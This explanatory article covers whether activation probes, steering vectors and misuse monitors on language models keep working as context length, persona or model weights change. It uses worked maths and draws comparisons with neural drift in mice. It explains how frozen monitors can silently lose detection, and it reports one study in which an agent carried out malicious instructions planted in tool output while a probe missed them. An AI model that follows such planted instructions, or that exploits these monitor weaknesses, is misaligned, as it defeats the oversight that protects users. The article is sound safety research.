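# Whether probes, steering vectors and activation monitors stay valid as a model's representations shift

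## What probes, steering vectors and monitors rely on, and what can change

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Some of those numbers carry information that matters for safety, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. A probe is a small classifier that reads one such property from the numbers. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the model's own while it runs to change how it behaves. Researchers usually fit both tools once, on one version of a model and one collection of texts. The tools then stay in use as conversations get longer, the model takes on other roles and its developer updates it. These changes may stop the tools from working.

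Developers like probes mainly because they add little to computing costs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that screening conversations for misuse with a second language model adds about 25% to those costs when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku screens for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe uses numbers that the main model has already computed, and the paper puts its overhead at about 0.1%. That figure is illustrative, because the true one depends on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential.

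Several large developers now use probes outside the laboratory. The findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed the misuse probes that Google runs in its public Gemini models. Anthropic introduced probes to detect cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote at the time that the company might start blocking malicious traffic in real time. OpenAI uses activation probes as "layer 0" of the system that monitors its internal traffic, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions about monitoring in general that many techniques are new and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

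### From tokens to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example in which the word "cat" becomes token number 1777, whose vector begins with 0.41. At this stage the vector holds little beyond the token and its position in the text.

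The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) notes that it is the usual place to attach a probe. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

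An activation is the value of this running sum for one token after one layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the token's input vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the models studied in the paper, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 32,000 activations. A typical probe uses only those from a single layer, and sometimes only the one at the last token.

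An activation depends on its token and, through the attention blocks, on all the text before it. It also depends on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what each block computes. The same sentence can therefore produce different activations in two conversations or in two versions of a model.

### Directions

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a property. To measure the property in an activation *h*, they multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in the direction *w* and add up the products. This sum, written *w·h*, is large when the activation extends far along the direction.

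Researchers found empirically that this works, starting with word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Braun distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that models encode some properties as directions, from a strong one, that they encode nearly all of them this way. Braun judges the strong hypothesis almost certainly false for today's language models. In some small networks, for instance, moving further out along an axis leads to a different class of thing rather than more of the same property. The weak hypothesis has good support. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along them changes the model's behaviour.

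Reusing a direction requires more than this. The direction should point the same way in every context, its strength should grow steadily with the strength of the property, and moving along it should leave other properties unchanged. Braun treats these as ideals that real directions meet only in part. The first requirement matters most for a tool that has to keep working when the context changes.

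### From a probe to a monitor

The standard probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe it. Its maker collects texts with labels, say 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs each through the model and stores the activations. A training procedure then looks for a direction *w* and a constant *b* such that

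p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes close to 1 on the harmful texts and close to 0 on the harmless ones. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so that a confident mistake costs a great deal. Only *w* and *b* move during this training, and the language model stays as it is. The amount of data varies widely. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, whereas Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used at most 1,000 examples per property.

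A text has many tokens but the monitor needs one score, so the maker also has to choose a rule for combining tokens, called pooling. Duan uses only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Other probes average the activations over all tokens, or score every token and keep the highest score.

A frozen probe keeps the *w* and *b* from its original training, even if the model or its inputs later change. A refitted probe is trained from scratch on the changed model's activations.

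A probe becomes a monitor when its operator adds a threshold and an action. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of labelled examples. When a score exceeds it, the system can intervene before the model continues. The action can be mild, such as passing the conversation to a slower, more accurate classifier, or it can end the request. Khatri's software, an open-source library from Wrynx, can score each token as the model generates it and stop the request as soon as a score reaches the threshold. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the model usually outputs at least one more token before the stop takes effect.

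### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and its operator tries two thresholds. The counts are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 10 | 70% | 1% |

A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The two rates at the threshold in use are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but can't increase it, so reducing false alarms can mean missing more attacks.

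Operators of large services need very low false-positive rates because harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the stricter threshold catches 70 of them and raises nearly 10,000 false alarms.

Researchers often summarise a probe with a number that involves no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

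AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ that of the harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Since AUROC averages over all pairs, it depends little on the few highest-scoring harmless cases, and those decide how many false alarms a strict monitor raises. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unreliable for this reason and use a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Duan reports AUROC together with the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

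### Steering vectors

To compute a steering vector, researchers collect examples that show some behaviour and examples that do not, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h | behaviour present) − mean(h | behaviour absent).

To steer a model, researchers replace the activation *h* at the chosen layer with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. Later layers then use the altered activation. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the addition stops. Too large an α degrades the text, so comparisons between steering vectors have to control for side effects. Sadeghi and Becker do this by adjusting α for each vector so that all of them disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

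A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Researchers compute it by contrasting responses that show the trait with responses that do not. They can also use it as a probe by measuring how far an activation extends along it.

### What can change

Three kinds of change can carry a model away from the conditions in which somebody fitted a probe or steering vector.

The input can get longer. A probe trained only on prompts of a few hundred tokens may later be applied to a whole code repository. Each activation then reflects much more preceding text, and the pooling rule has to detect what may be a short harmful passage among many thousands of tokens.

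A conversation can also shift the role that the model plays. Developers train chat models to act as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, but some conversations draw the model away from that character, either through deliberate role-play or gradually over many turns. Researchers call this persona drift. It often occurs with longer input, but a single instruction to play a villain can change the role in a short prompt. Longer input and new roles don't change the weights, so a monitor may work less well than it did in testing even if the developer has changed nothing.

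Finally, the model itself can change through an update, which is any change to a deployed model's weights or their numerical precision. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, for instance to make it follow instructions or to specialise it for a customer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the existing weights fixed and training a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, an addition of rank 16 (the size Duan uses) has only about 131,000. Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 per number instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. QLoRA trains a LoRA addition on top of a quantized model.

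None of these updates changes the number of layers or the length of the activations, so a frozen probe still runs and returns a score. The software gives no warning that the score may have lost its meaning. A new release with a different architecture is easier to notice, because a direction with 4,096 numbers does not fit a model whose activations have 5,120.

### Four meanings of "still valid"

To say that a probe or steering vector "still works" after such a change can mean four things, and a tool can work in one sense but not in another.

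Staying valid can mean that the probe still ranks cases correctly, with harmful ones mostly scoring above harmless ones. Most studies report AUROC, which measures this.

An operator also needs the threshold to give the intended alarm rate, which good ranking does not guarantee. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but false alarms increase. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on an AI agent that used tools whose output contained planted malicious instructions. One monitor predicted with an AUROC of 0.922 whether the agent would carry out those instructions. At the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Missing all 38 cases is hard to attribute to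 the small sample alone, but Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and labels the result as insufficiently supported.

The alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts individual attempts or whole tasks. A monitor that flags 5% of harmless attempts will raise at least one alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks that involve ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The same arithmetic applies to a conversation that the monitor scores at every turn, although scores within one conversation are rarely independent.

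Validity can also mean that the direction still represents the property it was named after. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If all the harmful examples concern explosives and all the harmless ones concern cooking, a "harmfulness" probe may detect the topic instead. It would then rank similar test cases well but wrongly flag a history student's question about wartime bombing. High AUROC on familiar data cannot rule this out. A better test uses pairs of examples that differ in the property and little else. One of Duan's four datasets comes close to this, with dangerous prompts and safe ones that only sound dangerous.

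The remaining meaning applies to steering, where adding the vector should still change the behaviour in the intended way. A direction that is excellent for reading a representation can be poor for steering. For example, harmful texts might exceed harmless ones by 1 on average in each of two coordinates, with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The best classifier would give the second coordinate a ninth of the weight of the first, because it is a less reliable guide to any single text. The averages differ equally in both coordinates, but steering along the classifier's direction would move the second only a ninth as far as the first.

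Sadeghi and Becker measured this gap in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probing direction was. They computed their directions from a formula rather than by training logistic probes, so the exact figure may not apply to such probes. *RAPTOR* (2026), which uses a logistic probe's weights for steering, also cautions that higher probe accuracy alone does not make a steering vector reliable.

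The difference of averages can also fail. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), it had little effect when a property was present in the activations but did not line up with the final step that turns activations into words. Braun notes that even a vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and push others the wrong way. Successful steering can also have unwanted side effects. In earlier experiments that Braun cites, steering a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

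## The mathematics of a fixed readout

A linear probe reduces an activation *h* to a single score, s = *w·h* + b. The function that turns this score into a probability never changes the order of two scores, so the score alone decides which texts a monitor flags. With a frozen probe, a text's score can change only if its activation does. If the activation moves by a vector *d*, the new score is

*w*·(*h* + *d*) + b = s + *w·d*.

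The change in the score, *w·d*, equals the length of *w* times the length of *d* times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the part of the movement *d* that lies along *w* affects the score, so an update could move activations any distance at right angles to *w* without changing the probe's scores.

### How much of a movement reaches the score

Most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to any given *w*. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) includes a short proof that the cosine between two random directions in D dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/D. The variance is 1/D because the squares of a random unit vector's D coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/D. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine's standard deviation is 1/64, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about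 0.0125. A random movement is therefore typically within a degree of a right angle to *w*, and on average only about 1.25% of its length lies along *w*.

That protects a probe less than it seems to, because activations may move a long way. Suppose *w* has length 1 and activations vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. A typical activation then lies √4,096 = 64 units from the average. A movement of that length in a random direction changes the score by about 0.8 standard deviations on average.

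Small changes to each coordinate can add up to a large change in the whole vector. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated drift by adding random noise to the activations that a toxicity classifier reads. Each activation was a vector of 896 numbers, scaled to length 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per number reduced AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.50. They describe this as a drift of about one degree, but 896 such changes have a combined length of about 0.6, enough to turn the vector by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they added one fixed vector to every activation, which is hard to explain because such a change should leave the ranking almost intact. They caution that real updates may cause different drift.

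A movement of only 0.8 units along *w* can do just as much damage, since it changes the score by 0.8. This is a realistic worry because training does not change activations at random. For instance, fine-tuning a model to refuse more harmful requests may well change the activations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A worked example

The effect on a monitor also depends on whether all texts move together. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful texts follow the same distribution with mean 3. A threshold of 2.326 gives 1% false positives and about 75% true positives. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so

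AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table shows what happens to this monitor when the scores change and the threshold does not. The last column gives the true-positive rate after the operator has chosen a new threshold that gives 1% false positives.

| Change | False positives | True positives | AUROC | True positives with new threshold |
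|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores grow by a factor of 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Noise widens both distributions to 1.5 | 6% | 67% | 0.921 | 37% |
| The class difference turns by 60° | 1% | 20% | 0.856 | 20% |
| The class difference reverses | 1% | about 0% | 0.017 | about 0% |

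### Shifted scores

If every activation moves by the same *d*, every score changes by the same amount. A rise of 1 increases the false positive rate from 1% to about 9.2%. A fall of 1 cuts the true positive rate from 75% to about 37%. The fall is harder to notice because the monitor also raises fewer false alarms and may seem to have improved.

AUROC stays at 0.983 in both cases, because a shift preserves the ranking. *proxymate* (2026) proves that any transformation that keeps scores in their original order leaves AUROC unchanged. Recalibration that preserves this order therefore cannot repair a poor ranking.

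An operator can correct for a shift by setting a new threshold, using only harmless texts. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrated this on artificial 64-dimensional data. A large shift left AUROC unchanged at 0.804 but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%, close to chance. Changing only the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

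Operators can tell these two problems apart by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones. After a pure shift, the line has a slope of 1 and the points lie exactly on it. When Varshney weakened the signal to 60% of its strength, the slope fell to 0.69 and the points scattered around the line.

### Wider distributions

A wider spread pushes more harmless texts over the threshold even if their average score stays the same. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold T is

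1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

Increasing σ from 1 to 1.5 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 6%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how an update has changed that rate, and reports large changes after several real updates.

The right response depends on why the spread grew. If the new model produces larger activations, every score may grow by the same factor. The ranking then stays the same, and a new threshold fully restores the monitor. If each text's activation has instead moved by its own random amount, the classes overlap more. A new threshold then brings false positives back to 1%, but true positives fall to 37%. Refitting the probe doesn't help if this noise is equally strong in all directions, but it can help if the noise is concentrated along the old *w*, because the new probe can give that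 direction less weight.

### A rotated class difference

A probe also fails if the harmful and harmless texts remain well separated but in a different direction. Suppose *w* has length 1 and points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, 3 units away, with equal noise in all directions. An update turns the line between the averages by 60 degrees, while the harmless average stays in place. The harmful average is still 3 units away, but the distance along *w* is only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5. AUROC drops to Φ(1.5/√2), about 0.86, and true positives fall from 75% to 20%.

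The false-positive rate doesn't change, so an operator who tests only harmless texts will see nothing wrong. Choosing a new threshold would not help. Refitting the probe to the new direction restores its AUROC to 0.983. Realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old space, does the same if the map is accurate.

AUROC can understate the effect of a smaller rotation. At 30 degrees, AUROC falls only to 0.967, but the true positive rate at the old threshold falls to 61%.

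Probes on real models often lose less than this calculation suggests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four models with later versions trained from them. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the four versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe found, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine rule.

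One reason may be that real noise is not equal in all directions. The angle itself can also be misleading. In the worked example, if the class difference kept its 3 units along *w* and gained 1.73 units perpendicular to *w*, it would turn by 30 degrees. The frozen probe would work exactly as well as before, though a refitted probe would do better.

Sampling error can even make a direction appear to turn when it has not. Researchers estimate the class difference from a limited number of texts, so two estimates from the same model already disagree. Varshney gives a formula for this. If researchers split n texts per class into two halves and compute the difference of averages in each, the expected cosine between the results is about

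1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/D,

where ρ is the distance between the classes divided by the standard deviation of the noise in one dimension. With ρ = 3, 1,000 texts per class and 4,096 dimensions, the expected cosine is only about 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. Varshney measured much larger separations in a small Qwen model, where ρ was between 33 and 61. With 256 texts per class, the expected cosines there were between 0.978 and 0.994. A cosine between an old and a new direction therefore means little unless researchers also report how well two estimates agree within one model.

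### A reversed direction

If harmful texts shift to scoring an average of 3 standard deviations below harmless ones instead of 3 above, AUROC becomes Φ(−3/√2), about 0.017. A complete reversal turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, because the probe now misranks every pair it used to rank correctly. At the old threshold, the monitor still flags 1% of harmless texts but almost no harmful ones.

When AUROC is near 0.5, the frozen direction no longer separates the classes, and only a refit can show whether another direction does. When it is near 0, the direction separates them very well but ranks them in reverse. Changing the sign of *w* would restore the ranking, but that may be the wrong repair. Suppose a "truth" probe detects whatever the model's current character would assert. It would work in ordinary conversations and reverse when the model plays a committed liar, so changing the sign would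 fix the role-play and break the ordinary conversations. Experiments with replayed conversations have produced reversals of this general kind.

How to interpret a reversal depends partly on whether the weights have changed. After an update, the new model may store the same property in different coordinates. Within a conversation, the weights are fixed and the later layers work as before, so a change of coordinates is less likely to explain a reversal. Researchers then have more reason to doubt that the direction ever represented the property it was named after.

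### Many networks that compute the same function

A rotation may seem an odd thing for training to produce if the model's behaviour stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically why behaviour need not prevent it. (Lukas Braun is not the Braun who wrote about the unreliability of steering vectors.) They study a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The first layer turns an input *x* into hidden activations *h* = W₁*x*, and the second turns these into the output W₂*h*. For any invertible matrix Q, a second network can use QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹. Its output is

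W₂Q⁻¹QW₁*x* = W₂W₁*x*,

the same as before, but its hidden activations are Q*h*. In the simplest case Q swaps two hidden numbers and the output weights swap with them. A frozen probe that read the first number now reads the second.

The solution manifold is the set of all weight settings that reach the lowest possible training error. A network can move through this set in small steps, changing its hidden activations while its answers on the training data stay the same. Braun and colleagues simulated such a random walk in a network with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, trained on 4 examples. In the basic version, each of 100 steps added random noise to the weights and then used ordinary training to return the error to its minimum. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden activations at the start quickly became inaccurate, but the network's own second layer kept working because it changed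 along with the first.

The hidden activations have more freedom in some parts of the manifold than in others. In some parts they can take almost any arrangement, and Braun and colleagues arranged them to form a picture of an elephant. Where the weights or activations are as small as possible, the similarities between inputs are fixed, and the activations can only be rotated or reflected. A frozen decoder can still fail there, but a rotation would be enough to realign it. Networks that tolerate random changes to their weights belong to this restricted group, but good performance on new data doesn't restrict the activations in this way.

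The mathematics assumes a convex, differentiable measure of error, such as squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. It makes no assumption about the training data or the learning algorithm, so it describes which solutions exist but does not establish whether training would move between them. In the simulation, the experimenters added the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) had earlier analysed how the randomness of continued training can itself cause such drift, also in a two-layer linear network. Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in small nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits, but they did not test language models.

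Large language models have an exact version of this freedom. *QuaRot* (2024), which presents a method for running models at 4-bit precision, relies on a theorem showing that engineers can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks without changing the output, provided they adjust the weights to match. The theorem requires normalisation that only divides each activation by its size, which rotation doesn't change. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, breaks the symmetry because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates. A random rotation of this kind would make a frozen probe almost useless without changing the model's output. Engineers who know the rotation can apply it to *w* and recover the original scores exactly.

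None of this shows that ordinary updates rotate a model's activations at random. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of the same design, and successive checkpoints of one training run, differ mainly by a rotation, but its evidence comes from very small models. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually aims to change behaviour, so it does not necessarily move the weights between equivalent solutions. LoRA is more constrained, because a rank-16 update cannot make the full-rank changes that a general rotation of 4,096 dimensions requires, although it can still move the few directions that a probe uses. Movement between equivalent solutions also cannot explain why a probe fails in a long conversation, because the weights stay fixed.

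## Brain recordings in which the neural code drifts and behaviour holds

Animals provide the best-documented cases of a network that keeps doing a task while its internal code changes. Neurons that respond to a place, a smell or an image on one day may not respond to it a month later, even though the animal's surroundings and behaviour seem the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to changes that accumulate, which excludes activity that fluctuates around a fixed average.

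Researchers mainly use two methods to follow the same neurons for weeks. In calcium imaging, they make neurons produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film it through a microscope. In the other method, they implant electrodes that pick up electrical spikes from nearby cells. They then often fit a decoder, usually a linear classifier, to estimate from the recorded activity what the animal sees or does. A decoder is in effect a probe for brains, so one trained on the first day and tested weeks later corresponds to a frozen probe, and one retrained each day corresponds to a refitted probe.

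### Places and choices

Many cells in the hippocampus, a structure involved in spatial memory, fire mainly when the animal is in one spot, called the cell's place field. Researchers imaged 515 to 1,040 hippocampal cells in each of four mice over 45 days, while the mice ran back and forth along a familiar 84-centimetre track. About 20% of the cells had a place field on any given day, but the set of cells changed between days. Of the cells with a place field in one session, about a quarter also had one five days later, and about 15% had one 30 days later. Cells that had a place field in more than one session nearly always had it in the same spot.

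These few cells were enough to locate the mouse. Decoders tested on the day they were trained nearly always had a median error below 7 centimetres. With gaps of up to 30 days between training and testing, the median error was between about 7 and 13 centimetres. But these decoders used only cells that had place fields on both days. A frozen probe can't be restricted in this way, because nobody knows in advance which of its inputs will keep their meaning.

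In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) had five mice run through a virtual T-shaped maze over about a month. White or black walls at the start indicated whether a left or right turn would earn a reward, and the mice chose correctly nearly every time. The researchers imaged the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into movement. On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about the type of trial. Only about 2% of these neurons were informative on every day the researchers could identify them. Even so, a decoder trained and tested on the same day worked about equally well throughout.

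A fixed decoder became less accurate as the interval grew, though it stayed better than chance. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that a stable readout might be enough for above-chance performance, but that doing better would probably require a readout that changes with the code. The mice performed almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily have such a readout, because a brain can use far more neurons than the decoders, which used at most 100.

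The result is more telling because the mice needed this region. When the researchers silenced it in a separate group, correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance, and the effect was similar weeks after training. The researchers caution that the silencing may have spread to neighbouring regions.

### Smells

Fixed decoders did worst in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) implanted electrodes in six mice and followed 379 neurons for 32 days (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*). Every eight days they presented four or eight odours, seven times each. A linear classifier trained on the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74% of odours correctly on the first day and 33% on day 32, when guessing would have given 25%. Training on several earlier days together did not help.

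The information was still there, because classifiers trained and tested within one day deteriorated only slightly over the month. The pattern of activity for each odour had turned by an average of about 1.3 degrees a day. A curve fitted to the angles between old and new patterns levelled off at 89.4 degrees, close to the 90 degrees at which the patterns would have nothing in common.

The mice in this experiment only had to smell the odours, so there was no behaviour to compare with the drift. Schoonover and colleagues therefore paired one odour with a foot shock in another group of five mice. These mice kept trying to escape from that odour for the rest of the experiment, even though its representation changed about as fast as those of neutral odours. Unlike the silencing experiment in the parietal cortex, this result doesn't show whether the mice were using this region to recognise the odour.

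Daily exposure slowed the drift. Neural responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. Once the daily exposure stopped, responses to both kinds drifted by about 1 degree a day.

### Images

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed 12 mice the same moving stripes and 30-second film of natural scenes about once a week for five to seven weeks. In the roughly one-fifth of neurons that responded to both, responses to the stripes changed little, while responses to the film changed progressively. About 73% of the response peaks for stripes kept their size, compared with 54% for the film. A neuron's stability therefore depended on what the mouse was seeing. The difference was small or absent in three of the mice, and Marks and Goard found no clear reason why.

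Marks and Goard scrambled the film for two mice, keeping its simpler visual statistics but removing its recognisable shapes, and the responses drifted about as much as before. This did not support the obvious explanation, that natural scenes are more complex.

Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, analysed a much larger set of recordings from six visual areas. The Allen Institute had imaged nearly 60,000 neurons in sessions on different days and recorded nearly 100,000 with electrodes within single sessions. Responses to films drifted in all six areas over minutes to days. Deitch and colleagues measured each neuron's overall activity separately from its tuning, meaning which moments of the film it responded to. Both changed for films. For moving stripes, overall activity changed but tuning stayed stable in most areas, which helps explain why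 earlier studies of tuning had found the visual cortex stable.

In *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features*, Wang, de Laittre and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on brain recordings from mice watching a film. Performance fell by about 50% when they tested the decoders on a second session 90 minutes later. The loss was five to six times larger for fast local movement than for the slowly changing background. The researchers pooled neurons from several mice and passed the activity through a neural network trained to match it with the film before decoding, so a simple linear readout of one brain might lose more or less.

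### Codes that stay stable

Drift is common but not universal, and van der Veldt and colleagues list several exceptions in their review. Bats that fly fixed routes have exceptionally stable spatial codes, and some neurons in monkeys respond to the same faces for months. In zebra finches, a forebrain region called HVC controls the timing of a song that the adult bird repeats almost unchanged. HVC activity drifts little while the bird performs, but it can drift during practice singing or after sleep.

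The evidence on motor cortex is mixed. Marks and Goard cite many studies that found stable codes for movement, and others in which single neurons changed while the population as a whole stayed stable. They note that electrodes probably oversample very active neurons, which may make a region look more stable than it is.

A neural code can drift even when its input is stable. The olfactory bulb relays signals from the nose to the piriform cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that the bulb's responses to odours stayed relatively stable over six months. The drift that Schoonover and colleagues measured therefore probably arises in the piriform cortex or in its connections with the bulb.

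### Could something else look like drift?

If a microscope or an electrode moves slightly between sessions, researchers can unknowingly compare different neurons. To test for this, Schoonover and colleagues compared the shape of each neuron's electrical signal on the first and last day. The median correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. Their experiment with familiar odours is better evidence. Losing track of neurons would have affected responses to all odours alike, but in the same neurons and sessions, responses to familiar odours drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones. Marks and Goard's recordings rule out the same error in a similar way, because responses to stripes stayed stable.

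Changes in behaviour are harder to exclude. A mouse may run faster, look elsewhere or become less alert, and all of these affect neural activity. Driscoll and colleagues therefore predicted each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position in the maze and the type of trial. Models fitted on one day worked well on neighbouring days but failed after several weeks, although the mice still behaved within a similar range. Marks and Goard tracked the pupils of four mice and found no clear link between drift and eye movements or alertness.

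Wang and colleagues summarise a dispute about drift in the visual cortex. Xia and colleagues found that a fixed linear decoder could identify one-second segments of a film after weeks of drift, and concluded that drift mostly affects dimensions that don't carry information about the film. Sadeh and Clopath objected that alertness and movement dominate activity in this region, and that changes in them correlate strongly with the apparent drift. Wang and colleagues trained their network to pick out activity shared across mice, which should reduce the influence of any one animal's state. They still found a large loss, and argue that one-second segments are too long to reveal it.

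Measured behaviour thus does not seem to explain most of the drift, but unmeasured behaviour might explain some of it. Deitch and colleagues accept that unmeasured variables could affect the neurons they recorded, and argue that these would produce drift only if they changed gradually. Some plausibly do, for example if a mouse slowly loses interest in a film it has seen many times. A 2026 paper reports one such effect in its title, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*.

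### How behaviour could survive

In the simplest account, drift mostly happens in directions that don't affect behaviour. If other brain regions read the code linearly, as a probe does, changes at right angles to their weights don't alter what they read. Neuroscientists call these directions the null space of the readout.

Driscoll and colleagues argue that drift can stay mostly within this space without coordination, because random changes in a large population do. But errors still build up, only more slowly. Suppose the activity of 100 neurons moves one unit a day in a random direction. Typically, about a tenth of a unit of each day's movement lies along the reader's weights. If the daily steps are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of time, reaching 0.5 units after 25 days and 1 unit after 100. Later modelling of the parietal recordings found that drift there harms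 a linear readout less than random changes would, but that a fixed readout still keeps losing accuracy.

Redundancy also helps keep behaviour stable. Suppose each neuron in a group is more active before left turns than before right turns, by half the standard deviation of its noise, and that the noise is independent between neurons. A decoder that adds up the activity of 16 such neurons is right 84% of the time, and one that adds up 100 is right 99% of the time. If half the neurons in each group lose their preference, accuracy falls to 69% with 16 neurons but only to 89% with 100. This agrees with Driscoll and colleagues' comparison of decoders with 30, 50 and 100 neurons. Real neurons share some of their noise, so adding more helps less than this calculation suggests.

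Neurons that reverse their preference harm a fixed decoder more than neurons that lose it. If half the neurons in the example switched from left to right, the two halves would cancel and both groups would fall to chance. In the parietal cortex, many neurons gained or lost a preference, but only about 5% switched to the opposite one. Driscoll and colleagues say this is why their fixed decoders kept working at all.

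### Readers that keep learning

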